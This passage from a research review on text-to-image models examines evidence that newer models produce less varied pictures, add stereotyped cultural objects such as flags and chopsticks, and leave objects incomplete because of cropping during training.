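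A Google DeepMind study suggests that newer models can produce more variety. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) had people compare sets of eight pictures from two models and judge which set varied more in a named feature, such as the colour of apples. Of five models, the newer Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 did not significantly beat any rival. The two studies have no model in common, and they measure different things. Raters in the DeepMind study counted the distinct values in each set, so six red apples, one green and one yellow make three colours and may look varied. A count over hundreds of pictures would show that the model makes mostly red apples. The decline in variety is therefore well supported for the open models that Rassin and colleagues tested,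 but it can't be generalised to all newer image models.

### Captions that leave out the obvious

Rassin and colleagues attribute defaults to reporting bias, the tendency to leave obvious details out of captions. Nearly all pictures captioned just "banana" show yellow bananas, so a model also makes nearly all bananas yellow when a prompt doesn't specify a colour.

They tested this on three versions of Stable Diffusion trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each model, they chose 50 combinations of a concept and a feature, such as the shape of cookies. They collected up to 150 LAION captions per concept that mentioned the object without stating or implying the feature. For example, they excluded "A classic chocolate chip cookie" because it implies a round cookie. They generated 20 pictures from each caption and compared how often each value of the feature appeared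 in those pictures and in the original LAION images.

| Model | Prompts | Correlation with LAION | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION captions | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | New prompts | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LAION captions | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | New prompts | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION captions | 0.73 | 0.13 |
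| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | New prompts | 0.61 | 0.18 |

With LAION's own captions, the two mixes would have matched if about one picture in nine had a different value. The match was looser, but still substantial, for the prompts GPT-4o wrote.

The older models are about as varied as the web pictures they learned from. The LAION images themselves scored only 0.64 to 0.65, so the top model score of 0.64 is in line with the training data, even though it is well below the maximum of 1.

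This is good evidence that these models copy the mix of values in their data, but weaker evidence about why the mix is skewed. Most bananas in shops are yellow, so pictures of bananas would be mostly yellow even if every caption gave the colour. Rassin and colleagues did not isolate the effect of captions, which would require comparing images whose captions name the colour with images whose captions don't, or training two models on the same pictures, one with brief captions and one with detailed ones.

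The test also can't explain why Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, which score around 0.47, are the least varied models. It covers only Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.4 and 2.1, whose training images are public. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 may have been trained on more uniform data, or a later stage of training may have narrowed their output.

### What a model does, and what it can do

GRADE measures how regular a feature is, but it doesn't test whether the model could draw anything else. DIMCIM, short for "Does-It Metric, Can-It Metric", measures both, with a separate score for each. Teotia and colleagues built it on captions from MS-COCO. A language model removed details about the main object from each caption to make open prompts such as "A table in a living room". It then added one detail at a time to make explicit prompts such as "A metal table in a living room". The benchmark has 30 kinds of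 object, 494 attributes, 930 open prompts and 14,641 explicit ones, and excludes people.

A visual question-answering model scores each picture by its probability of answering "yes" to a question such as whether the picture shows a metal table. The score for "metal" is its average over the pictures minus the average for the other materials. Suppose that pictures from the open prompt average 0.9 for wood, 0.2 for glass and 0.1 for metal:

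- Wood scores $0.9 - 0.15 = 0.75$.
- Glass scores $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$.
- Metal scores $0.1 - 0.55 = -0.45$.

The "does it" score is 1 minus the average of these numbers, ignoring their signs, which here is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A model that favoured no material would score 1. The "can it" score uses the explicit prompts. If pictures of "a metal table" average 0.8 for metal and 0.2 for the other materials, the model scores 0.6 on that request.

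If a model draws tables so badly that no material is recognisable, all the averages are low and close together, and the model appears perfectly balanced on the "does it" score. The two scores therefore need to be read together.

| Model | Parameters | Does it | Can it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int (Meta, unreleased) | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
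| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

As the models grew from 1.5 to 8.1 billion parameters, they got better at drawing what a prompt asked for, but their images varied slightly less when the prompt left details open. FLUX.1 dev's images varied even less, and it did worse than smaller models on requests for curly-haired dogs, foals and boats on land.

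The fall from 0.815 to 0.799 is small, and changing a single setting can produce a larger one. When Teotia and colleagues raised the strength of classifier-free guidance in Flow-Int from 2 to 7.5, its "does it" score fell from 0.839 to 0.802 and its "can it" score rose from 0.261 to 0.315. This is the same trade-off within one model of fixed size, and it is direct evidence that guidance strengthens defaults.

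Many of the defaults in the benchmark meet both requirements for an implicit assumption. The models drew passenger planes, wooden tables and perched birds when the prompt didn't specify these details, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large could draw military planes, glass tables and flying birds when prompted to.

In other cases, a model often draws something unasked but rarely on request. Teotia and colleagues list "closed refrigerator" among these unexpected failures, and their illustrated examples are birds with closed wings from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and full refrigerators from Flow-Int. Stating a default in the prompt can therefore make it less likely to appear. Reporting bias may explain this. If people hardly ever write "closed" in a caption about an ordinary closed refrigerator, a model has little chance to learn what the word means there. Nobody has tested this explanation on the refrigerators.

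Teotia and colleagues also compared defaults with training images, using a version of Flow-Int trained only on CC12M, a public set of about 12 million captioned images. Across all attributes, the "does it" scores of the generated and training pictures correlated at 0.85. Unlike the LAION test, this one used training pictures of each object regardless of what their captions left out.

Flying birds were an exception, fairly common in the training images but rare in the generated ones. Reporting bias would explain this if captions of flying birds usually include the word "flying", because the plain word "bird" would then appear mostly with perched ones. The researchers did not check the captions, but they conclude that adding more pictures of a variant that the model rarely generates may not be enough to change a default.

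### Counts on the models of 2026

All the models in the GRADE and DIMCIM tables date from 2024 or earlier. *ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An et al., 2026) tested six newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, on 150 Chinese words for abstract ideas such as loyalty and freedom. Each prompt contained only the word and a request for a picture without text. These words leave even more to the model than "a cookie" does, including what object to draw, because an idea like freedom has no shape or colour.

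A vision-language model judged whether each picture expressed the idea, using questions based on dictionary definitions. To measure variety, the researchers compared the pictures for each word directly, as well as written descriptions of each picture's central image or metaphor. They classed a word as low in variety for a model when both measures fell below the median for all six models.

| Model | Pictures that expressed the idea | Words with low variety, of 150 |
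|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 90.4% | 112 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 79.6% | 49 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 53.6% | 65 |
| GLM-Image | 48.7% | 19 |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 26 |
| NextStep-1.1 | 10.2% | 37 |

GPT Image 2 was the most accurate model and by far the most repetitive. It kept drawing wedding rings and hearts for marriage and a flying bird for freedom. This resembles the trade-off Rassin and colleagues found between following the prompt and varying the result. But Nano Banana 2 was much more accurate than Qwen-Image-2.0 and produced repetitive images for fewer words, so higher accuracy doesn't always come with this much repetition.

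For 31% of the words, NextStep-1.1 produced pictures that looked different from one another but used the same metaphor. The description measure detected this repetition, which a comparison of pixels or style would miss.

With only three pictures per word, the result for any single word is weak. The totals over 150 words are much more reliable, though "low" here means low compared with the other five models. The accuracy figures are less reliable than they look, because on 90 images that people also scored, the automatic scores correlated with the human ones at 0.36, while the human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.62.

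*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) likewise found little variety in the pictures that GPT Image 2 and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 made from a prompt alone. One prompt, "A cat is curled up next to a light teddy bear", leaves open the cat's coat, the furniture, the lighting and the camera angle.

Counts on current models also depend on the judge, the vision-language model that labels the images. Dai and colleagues' figure of 52% stereotyped pictures for Qwen-Image came from one judge. A second judge labelled only 37% of the same pictures as stereotyped, because it answered "neither" more often. The two gave opposite labels to only 0.8% of images. A rule such as "at least 80%" could therefore detect a default with one judge and miss it with the other.

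Refusals can also distort a count. In the same study, Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21% of the open prompts, mostly ones about race, religion and professions. Its measured defaults describe only the pictures it returned.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues repeated GRADE's count of everyday objects with 100 pictures per prompt. It is therefore still unknown how often a leading model of 2026 draws a round cookie, though the evidence on abstract words and stereotypes gives little reason to expect much variety.

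### Features that nobody asks about

GRADE and DIMCIM both get most of their list of features from a language model. The idea goes back to *OpenBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024). Earlier tests of bias had checked a fixed set of attributes, such as gender and skin tone. OpenBias instead has a language model read a collection of captions and propose biases that might appear in pictures of them. The image generator then draws the captions, and a visual question-answering model checks the pictures for each proposed bias. The severity of a bias is 1 minus the normalised entropy, so a higher severity corresponds to a lower GRADE score.

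D'Incà and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2 and XL and found defaults that no list of social attributes would contain, such as yellow trains and Apple laptops. The automatic judge agreed with people about the most common value in 67% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that the language model may fail to propose some biases.

*MineTheGap* (2025), which describes a search for prompts whose images vary less than they could, gives examples of OpenBias missing defaults. It reports running OpenBias on 200 prompts found by the search. OpenBias's language model proposed only 19 different kinds of bias across all 200. For "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket", it suggested the kind of animal and the material of the basket, then dropped both because the prompt already specified them. It suggested nothing that the prompt leaves open. Because the prompts were chosen with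 a rival method, they don't show how often OpenBias misses defaults in general. But they do show that it can miss them when the language model suggests only attributes of things the prompt mentions.

Every method that works from questions has the same gap. Counting cookie shapes will not reveal that a glass of milk stands beside every cookie, and asking about a car's colour will not reveal that its rear half is missing. Rassin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure features outside their list.

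Replacing the list with a general impression doesn't solve the problem. Albuquerque and colleagues gave people pairs of picture sets to compare for variety. In some pairs, one set varied more in a particular feature, and in others the two varied equally. For sets of four pictures, people answered correctly 30% of the time when the question did not name the feature and 82.5% of the time when it did. The first figure is low partly because people couldn't know which kind of variety counted. Still, someone who glances over a page of pictures and finds them varied may well overlook a feature that never changes.

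The Vendi Score is an automatic measure that needs no list. It uses the numbers a vision network produces for each picture to measure how different the pictures in a set are from one another. With the best choice of network, it agreed with human judgements of variety about 65% of the time in the same study. The score is a single number, so it doesn't identify what the pictures have in common.

Triaridis and colleagues get their list from real examples instead. A language model receives small groups of real items and notes what some of them share and where they differ. A second pass merges the notes into one list and counts how often each feature occurs. The researchers tested this on artificial weather reports for which they knew the varying features, and the recovered list was almost identical to the true one. On 484 real web pages, the procedure found 5,484 features, far more than anyone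 would list in advance.

For pictures, the method can find features as specific as a low camera angle or a child holding an ice cream. A researcher could then check whether generated pictures show the same range. The method still depends on the collection of real examples. If every cookie photographed in that collection is round, comparing the photographs will not suggest that a cookie could be square.

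## Objects added by cultural association: food, utensils and national symbols

When a prompt includes a dish, a country or a people, the model often adds objects that the user didn't request. It may add chopsticks to a picture of ramen, or shamrocks to a picture of a birthday party in Ireland.

Some of these additions are objects that people familiar with the scene would expect, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. Others are misplaced objects from a different culture, such as a kimono at a Korean festival. A third group are emblems, which signal a place but have no part in the scene, such as a national flag on a breakfast table. The same object can belong to any of these groups, depending on the picture. Chopsticks are expected beside a bowl of ramen, misplaced beside a dish that people eat with their fingers, and close to an emblem if the model adds them whenever a prompt mentions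 China.

These roles also affect whether an object counts as an implicit assumption. If the words "Hindu wedding" imply a sacred fire, a picture without one is a mistake. A misplaced object may mean the model can't draw the right one. Emblems are the clearest examples of implicit assumptions, since a birthday party in Ireland doesn't imply a flag and image models can draw parties without flags.

### Dishes described by the people who eat them

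Food is a useful test because people in most places can say what a dish looks like and how they eat it. Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024), in *The World Wide Recipe*, collected this knowledge in a dataset, World Wide Dishes. In April and May 2024, they used a web form to ask people about dishes from their own national, ethnic or cultural background. They shared the form through WhatsApp groups, mailing lists and local volunteers, and built the site to work over slow mobile connections. The form asked about each dish's ingredients, occasion, time of day, drinks and usual utensils. The 201 contributors described 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. About two thirds of the dishes are African. When the dishes were matched by name, 462 of the 765 were missing from World Cuisines, a larger collection drawn from Wikipedia.

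The researchers then used DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate pictures of 30 dishes from each of five African countries, plus a set of dishes from the United States. Fifty-two reviewers from the six countries judged whether the pictures showed food at all and whether they showed the right dish.

| Country | Food: DALL-E 2 | Food: DALL-E 3 | Food: SD 2.1 | Right dish: DALL-E 2 | Right dish: DALL-E 3 | Right dish: SD 2.1 |
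|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100% | 100% | 90% | 77% | 83% | 42% |
| South Africa | 94% | 81% | 60% | 32% | 54% | 16% |
| Kenya | 88% | 81% | 70% | 23% | 39% | 16% |
| Algeria | 73% | 95% | 42% | 5% | 29% | 10% |
| Nigeria | 82% | 95% | 67% | 18% | 16% | 4% |
| Cameroon | 77% | 95% | 87% | 19% | 15% | 3% |

For dishes from Cameroon, DALL-E 3 nearly always drew food but drew the right dish only 15% of the time. When the models failed, they tended to draw a generic soup or stew with assorted vegetables. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on dishes from four of the countries and slightly worse on those from Nigeria and Cameroon. The Nigerian figures depend on only four reviewers, but that small number can't explain the large gap between the United States and the other countries.

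The reviewers also noted that the models often showed African dishes in rough clay bowls or bowls with generic "African" patterns, regardless of how the dish is usually served. Nearly all American dishes appeared on finished wood, such as a serving board or a table, and the American reviewers didn't consider this a stereotype. The wood may appear just as regularly as the clay bowls, but showing every African dish in a clay bowl implies that Africans live as they did long ago.

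There is much less evidence on extra items and utensils. The review form had boxes for wrong utensils, missing utensils and utensils that shouldn't be there, but Magomere and colleagues don't report how often people ticked them. They also asked LLaVA 1.6, a visual question-answering model, whether the picture included drinks, side dishes or condiments, and which utensils it showed, with the options fork, spoon, knife, chopsticks and none. The paper shows the answers in charts but doesn't give the numbers. The utensil options didn't include two utensils together, so a picture with a knife and fork had no correct answer.

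The question about crockery shows how much the options matter. LLaVA's most common answer for the material was "ceramic", while the human reviewers repeatedly noticed clay. Both can be right, since ceramics are made from clay, but a count of ceramic dishes would miss the stereotype the reviewers saw.

### How to count chopsticks

World Wide Dishes includes chopsticks as a possible answer, but it doesn't give a number for how often they appear with the food of a particular country. A count designed for this purpose could use Thai rice dishes, which people in Thailand normally eat with a spoon and fork:

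1. Write prompts that don't mention tableware, such as "a photo of green curry with rice". The wording that Magomere and colleagues print asks for food "served, ready to be eaten", which invites a plate and perhaps cutlery.
2. Write matching prompts that describe the food without naming the dish or the country. If chopsticks appear with the name but not with the description, the name is bringing them in.
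3. Generate at least 100 pictures per prompt from new seeds, and ask a separate yes-or-no question about each utensil.
4. Ask people from the country how they eat the dish, and compare their answers with the pictures.

The comparison requires a utensil's frequency both among all pictures and among those that show any utensil, because whether a picture shows one at all depends partly on the habits of food photographers. Suppose 60 of 100 pictures of a Thai curry show a utensil, and 45 of those show chopsticks. Chopsticks appear in 45% of all the pictures, well below the 80% threshold for a default. But they appear in 75% of the pictures that show any utensil, so most of those pictures would mislead a viewer about how Thais eat curry.

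World Wide Dishes could provide part of the baseline for such a count because its contributors listed the usual utensils. For eru, a Cameroonian soup of shredded leaves, they listed "fingers". But the dataset has few dishes from the countries most relevant to chopsticks, with 23 from Japan, eight from China and one each from Thailand and Vietnam.

The automatic judge also needs checking, because image-reading models can accept wrong captions. *MiSCHiEF* (Banerjee, Madi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can tell a correct caption from a very similar wrong one. Its 279 cultural pairs differ in details such as a kente cloth in place of a poncho. Qwen 3B, a small open model, accepted 99% of the correct captions but rejected only 62.5% of the wrong ones. LLaVA-NeXT-Video accepted every caption. GPT-4o accepted about 80% of the correct captions and rejected about 84% of the wrong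 ones.

A judge that says "yes" too easily inflates the count. Let $h$ be the share of pictures with chopsticks that it labels correctly, and $f$ the share of pictures without chopsticks that it wrongly labels as having them. If the true share is $p$, the measured share is $m = hp + f(1-p)$, so

$$p = \frac{m - f}{h - f}$$

With Qwen's rates, $h = 0.99$ and $f = 0.375$, a measured share of 50% would mean a true share of about 20%. Chopsticks are probably easier to recognise than the details in these caption pairs, so the real error should be smaller. Researchers can measure this error by having people label a sample of the same pictures.

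### When the model hardly knows the thing

The low scores for African dishes raise the more basic problem that a model may add objects to a dish it can't draw. Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CuRe* with 300 items from 64 countries. They took the items from Wikimedia, the family of sites that includes Wikipedia, and divided them equally among food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people.

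One example is banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. The model drew a bank when the prompt gave only the name, and a man instead of food when the prompt added Ghana. The picture looked something like banku only when the prompt also included the word "dumpling", and even then it looked like a generic dumpling to people from Ghana.

Three raters of the relevant nationality scored each image from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to find such an image in their country, how likely it was to show the named item, and how closely it resembled four real photographs.

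| Model | Could be from the country | Shows the named item | Resembles real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.99 | 2.53 | 2.40 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 2.81 | 2.25 | 2.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.72 | 2.18 | 2.09 |

All three models scored higher for the country than for the item. They may depict the general look of a place better than the particular things that come from it, although people may be more generous when the question is vaguer. The newest model was only slightly more culturally accurate than the oldest, scoring 0.27 points higher on the first question. Picture quality, however, improved considerably. Rege and colleagues calculate that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat version 1.5 about 93% of the time in blind comparisons of quality.

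### Neighbouring cultures and national emblems

A picture can contain the right kind of object from the wrong country, and often only people who know both countries will notice. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) had people judge Google Gemini's pictures of their own cultures. The eight countries were Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. The researchers generated three pictures for each of 13 prompts per country, such as "Generate an image of a birthday party in [country]", for a total of 312. Team members from each country scored the pictures and discussed them with two or three other people from the same culture. With only 16 outside evaluators, the study is more useful for learning what insiders notice than for measuring exact rates.

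The Kazakh evaluators found clothing and buildings that mixed in Kyrgyz, Uzbek, Mongolian, Chinese, Georgian and Russian elements. The South Korean evaluators found Chinese and Japanese elements in pictures of Korea, which they considered demeaning or insensitive because outsiders often confuse the three cultures. They also thought many pictures looked more like Korean television dramas than Korean life.

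People can miss a misplaced object even in pictures of their own country. Some of Gemini's pictures showed Swiss people in Bavarian lederhosen. The one German-speaking Swiss evaluator consistently marked these pictures down, but the French-speaking Swiss evaluators did not notice the mistake. A count by people with no connection to Switzerland would probably miss it too.

For Uganda, the problem was a narrow range of settings. The pictures showed rural areas and poor people even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital, and one evaluator objected to seeing grass-thatched huts in 2025. The Ugandan group judged 60% of the pictures demeaning, the highest share among the eight groups.

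The images of Irish birthday parties showed leprechaun hats, shamrocks, Irish flags and green and gold decorations. One evaluator suggested that Gemini had taken the prompt to mean an Irish-themed party. Reporting bias may explain this, though Kiden and colleagues did not test it. People have more reason to write "Ireland" in the caption of a photo of a St Patrick's Day party than in the caption of a photo of a birthday in Dublin.

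Images also reflect a particular culture when the prompt names no country. In the researchers' workshops before the evaluation, a request for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs. Participants disagreed about whether this was a problem. Some accepted that a vague request needs a default but objected to it always being Western.

These results may make Gemini look more repetitive than it is. The researchers noticed that it returned unusually similar pictures for similar prompts sent within a short time, even to different users. They suspect it was reusing work from earlier requests. If so, three pictures generated one after another are not independent samples.

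National symbols become especially obvious when the instruction asks for cultural relevance. In *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?*, Khanuja, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2024) tried to automate adapting pictures for audiences in other countries. People already do this by hand. For the US release of the Japanese cartoon *Doraemon*, for example, its producers replaced chopsticks with forks and spoons.

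The researchers started with about 600 pictures of single things, such as a food or an animal, from Brazil, India, Japan, Nigeria, Portugal, Turkey and the United States. In the simplest of their three methods, they prompted InstructPix2Pix, a 2023 image-editing model, to make each picture culturally relevant to another country. The model put the colours of the American flag on a burger and added Brazil's map and flag to another picture. For Japan, it inserted cherry blossoms and Mount Fuji where they made no sense.

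The other methods used a language model to rewrite a caption of the picture for the new country. An image editor then changed the picture to match the new caption, or a search program found a real photograph that matched it. People from each country rated the results. An edit succeeded if it visibly changed the picture, kept the same general category, such as food, and looked more relevant to the country than the original. The best method succeeded with about 30% of the pictures for Japan but only 5% for Nigeria. The methods with a language model did better than the direct instruction, which suggests that the image editor lacked information about what should replace the original object. Adding a flag is an easy solution when a model associates little else with a country's name. Current editors are far more capable, so the study is better evidence of how such emblems arise than of how often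 they appear now.

### What viewers expect without asking for it

*CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) measured what pictures lack, which counting additions doesn't reveal. It separated explicit cultural expectations, which come from the words of the prompt, from implicit ones, which people who know the culture would have although the prompt doesn't mention them. For "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", the couple is explicit, while the priest and the sacred fire are implicit. Ideally, a model's implicit assumptions, which are regularities in its pictures, would match viewers' implicit expectations.

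The study covers Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. The researchers took statements about customs from the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource based on interviews with members of each community. GPT-4o turned the statements into prompts about greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates. For example, a statement about how Indians greet their elders became "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple". Two language models and then three people who knew the culture checked each prompt, and 983 prompts remained.

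OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 dev each generated one picture per prompt, except that Imagen 3 refused 290 prompts, mostly because of a rule against depicting children. This left 3,637 pictures. Each was rated by three people who were born in the relevant country and had spent most of their childhood there. They scored how well the picture fitted the prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1. If they gave less than 1, they said whether the problem was explicit, implicit or both.

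On average, GPT-Image scored 0.85, Imagen 3 scored 0.79, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.66 and FLUX.1 dev scored 0.63. Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. Of those lower ratings, 50.3% were for explicit problems alone, 31.2% for implicit problems alone and 17.9% for both. The paper's headline figures of 68% for explicit failures and 49% for implicit ones are therefore shares of the lower ratings, equivalent to about 30% and 22% of all ratings.

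Surprisingly, the models did worse on what the prompts stated than on what they left out. This may be partly because of how raters classified the problems. When raters marked the words in a prompt that the picture got wrong, they often marked "Iranian", "Japanese" or "Brazilian", and one of their main reasons was that something specific to the country was missing. A rater who marked "Japanese" after noticing the absence of a ritual object that the prompt didn't mention may have recorded an implicit failure as an explicit one. The true share of implicit failures could therefore be higher than 22%.

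The share of comments about explicit problems also varied by country. It was about two thirds in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, roughly half in India, China and South Africa, and about a third in Japan and Iran, where most comments were about missing rituals, clothing or local settings.

These figures don't describe prompts in general, because the researchers chose scenes in which customs matter. The raters also often disagreed about how well pictures fitted the prompts, with an agreement score of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A verdict on any single picture is therefore weak evidence, though averages over almost 11,000 ratings are much more reliable.

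### Automatic measures that reward the flag

Nayak and colleagues also compared the human ratings with automatic measures of how well a picture fits its prompt. The best measure, the model UnifiedReward, had a correlation of 0.31 with the human ratings, compared with 0.38 between different people's ratings. The gap is small only because people agree so little. VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o and explains its scores, reached 0.30. Its explanations only partly matched the raters' complaints, averaging 2.19 out of 5 for overlap. Giving it the guidelines written for the human raters raised the correlation to 0.32 and the overlap to 2.37.

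Automatic measures of cultural relevance can also favour stereotyped objects. Khanuja and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each edited picture matched a sentence calling it culturally relevant to the country. The scores correlated somewhat with human ratings, but pictures with stereotyped additions such as flags also scored highly. An image model trained to raise this score would probably add more flags.

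Automatic judges can also miss misplaced objects. When Rege and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate pictures and explain its ratings, it sometimes treated details from the wrong culture as accurate, such as Chinese details for the Korean festival of Chuseok and Egyptian ones for Takht-e Fulad in Iran. The Korean evaluators in Kiden and colleagues' study found the same kinds of confusion demeaning. Newer judges may do better, but researchers would have to test them with people from the culture before relying on their counts.

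### Erasing a culture or reducing it to a token

Leaving out an expected object can erase part of a culture. A Hindu wedding without a priest or a fire may look to a Hindu viewer like another culture's ceremony in Indian clothes, and a viewer who has never attended one will learn something false. Magomere and colleagues make a similar argument about utensils, since how people use them at a meal is part of their heritage. A participant from Myanmar in Kiden and colleagues' workshops had tried almost every AI platform and could not get a recognisable picture of anything Rohingya. When a model leaves out cultural objects, it has to put something in their place, such as bacon and eggs for breakfast, so the picture is still not neutral.

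The argument against always adding such objects is that they give a false impression when they appear in every picture, even if they suit some occasions. The Mexican evaluators kept seeing colourful decorations from the Day of the Dead, an autumn holiday, which they blamed on the influence of the Pixar film *Coco*. The Pakistani evaluators recognised the national dress, the shalwar kameez, but in a theatrical version that nobody wears every day. The Irish evaluators found alcohol in many of the family pictures. A single picture of any of these things might be harmless, since each is part of the culture, but repeating it does harm by leaving no room for the rest of that culture.

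How much people mind these stereotypes depends on their situation. The Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but considered none of them demeaning, because the country uses the same idealised images to attract tourists. The Ugandan evaluators feared the pictures of their country would keep tourists away. Irish people living abroad reacted more strongly to the pints of Guinness than people in Ireland did, because they had heard the same joke in person.

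Adding more cultural objects does not simply reduce erasure and increase stereotyping. In Nayak and colleagues' study, raters complained most about missing implicit elements in pictures of Japan and Iran, and they also flagged stereotypes especially often for those two countries. The two complaints may concern different pictures, but the pattern suggests that the models often added the wrong objects, not just too many or too few.

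In the same study, raters' overall scores for pictures correlated much more strongly with how well the pictures fitted the prompt (0.68) than with whether they contained a stereotype (−0.21). This probably understates the harm of repetition, because each rater saw only one picture per model for each prompt. A rater who saw one Irish party with a flag couldn't know that the next ten had flags too.

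One way to separate expected objects from emblems is to keep the country the same and change the occasion. A sacred fire should appear in pictures of Hindu weddings but not in pictures of an Indian family at breakfast. If shamrocks appear at an Irish birthday, in an Irish classroom and on an Irish bus, the model is adding them because of the country's name, not the scene. Objects should also appear as often as they do in real life. It is accurate to show the fire at nearly every Hindu wedding, but not to put a clay bowl under every Nigerian dish. Utensils should vary for dishes that people eat in several ways.

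This test requires a model that can draw the right object. For cultures that a model can barely depict, some of Kiden and colleagues' workshop participants would rather get a message that the system can't draw the object than a convincing picture of the wrong one. Their example was canjeero, a Somali flatbread, which a model might replace with Indian chapati or Ethiopian injera.

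## Objects left incomplete: why parts go missing and how to restore them

Image models also leave out parts of objects. A request for a car may produce a picture of only the front half, with the rear beyond the edge of the frame. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied such pictures from several models in *Penalizing Boundary Activation for Object Completeness in Diffusion Models*. Their other examples include a bathtub and a cap missing their right halves. They counted a picture as complete if its main object was mostly intact. The object incompleteness rate is the share of pictures that fail this test.

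### Cut off, hidden or misshapen

Parts of an object can be missing from view for other reasons. A van in front of the car hides its rear, but a viewer can tell that the rear is there. As in the earlier example of the horse, a requested close-up and a deformity inside the frame also differ from an object left incomplete.

*SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the visible defects of generated pictures into five kinds, including wrong numbers of parts, merged or disconnected parts, and single parts that look warped or smeared. *MagicMirror* (2025) treats a missing or badly attached part as a fault in the object's anatomy. Deformity and incompleteness need different remedies, since moving a horse towards the centre of the picture will not restore a missing leg.

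### How often objects are incomplete

When people judged the pictures, the incompleteness rate was 45.5% for Stable Diffusion 2, 30.1% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 18.0% for SDXL. SDXL had the lowest rate even though Stable Diffusion 3 is newer. Xu and colleagues also give 47.3% for DALL-E 2, but their reference for that model is DALL·E mini, a small open imitation by other developers, so the figure may not describe OpenAI's model.

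They then varied the prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The first three rows below use 1,200 kinds of object, including animals, furniture, tools, clothing and vehicles. The other rows use existing collections of captions and test prompts.

| Prompts | Incomplete |
|---|---|
| "a [object]" | 45.7% |
| "a [object] in the middle" | 44.3% |
| "a complete [object]" | 43.2% |
| Flickr30k captions | 40.3% |
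| COCO captions | 38.5% |
| DrawBench prompts | 22.5% |

The rate of incomplete objects fell only from 45.7% to 43.2% when the prompt asked for a complete object. With 1,200 pictures per row, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the drop could be due to chance. The low DrawBench figure comes from only 200 prompts.

These results make it hard to classify incompleteness as an implicit assumption. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew more than half of the objects whole, so it can draw them that way, but it could not do so reliably on request. Like the clocks that show 10:10, incomplete objects reflect partly an assumption and partly an inability to follow instructions. The average rate of incomplete objects, 46%, is also well below the 80% threshold for a default, though the model may nearly always cut off some kinds of object and nearly always draw others whole.

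### Cropping the training pictures

During training, the network processes pictures in batches, and the pictures in a batch normally need the same shape. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual solution, which is to resize each picture until its shorter side fits the target size, then cut a square from a random position along the longer side.

Suppose that a photograph is one and a half times as wide as it is high, and that a car in the middle fills 80% of its width. The square crop keeps two thirds of the photograph's width, so it cuts off between 17% and 29% of the car's length, depending on its position. A crop from the far left or far right takes the whole 29% from one end, so the network learns from a car without its bonnet or its boot.

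The caption usually stays the same after the crop. NovelAI, an AI storytelling and image generation company, pointed out this mismatch in a 2022 blog post about its changes to Stable Diffusion. A picture of a king labeled "crown" may no longer contain a crown once the crop has removed his head. The mismatch may also explain why the word "complete" has so little effect. If pictures of partial objects often have captions that describe whole ones, a model has little chance to learn how words relate to framing.

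NovelAI and Podell and colleagues both blamed cropping for incomplete objects, but without a controlled test. Xu and colleagues investigated two possible causes, the training pictures and the way programs prepare them. They first inspected 1,200 random pictures from datasets used to train diffusion models, including a part of LAION-5B selected for attractive images. Only 4% showed incomplete objects. If a model reproduces what is in its training data, the original pictures cannot account for a rate of 45.7% in its output.

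They then took 10,000 pictures from a subset of LAION-5B selected for attractive images and trained two copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 further, one on the original pictures and the other on randomly cropped versions. The incompleteness rate rose with cropping before levelling off at around the fifth pass through the data, while it kept falling without cropping.

To check whether the content of the 10,000 pictures caused these changes, the researchers split the generated objects into kinds that appeared in the pictures and kinds that did not. The two groups had nearly the same rates and followed the same trends. The model had apparently learned a general way of framing objects, which it also applied to kinds absent from the extra training.

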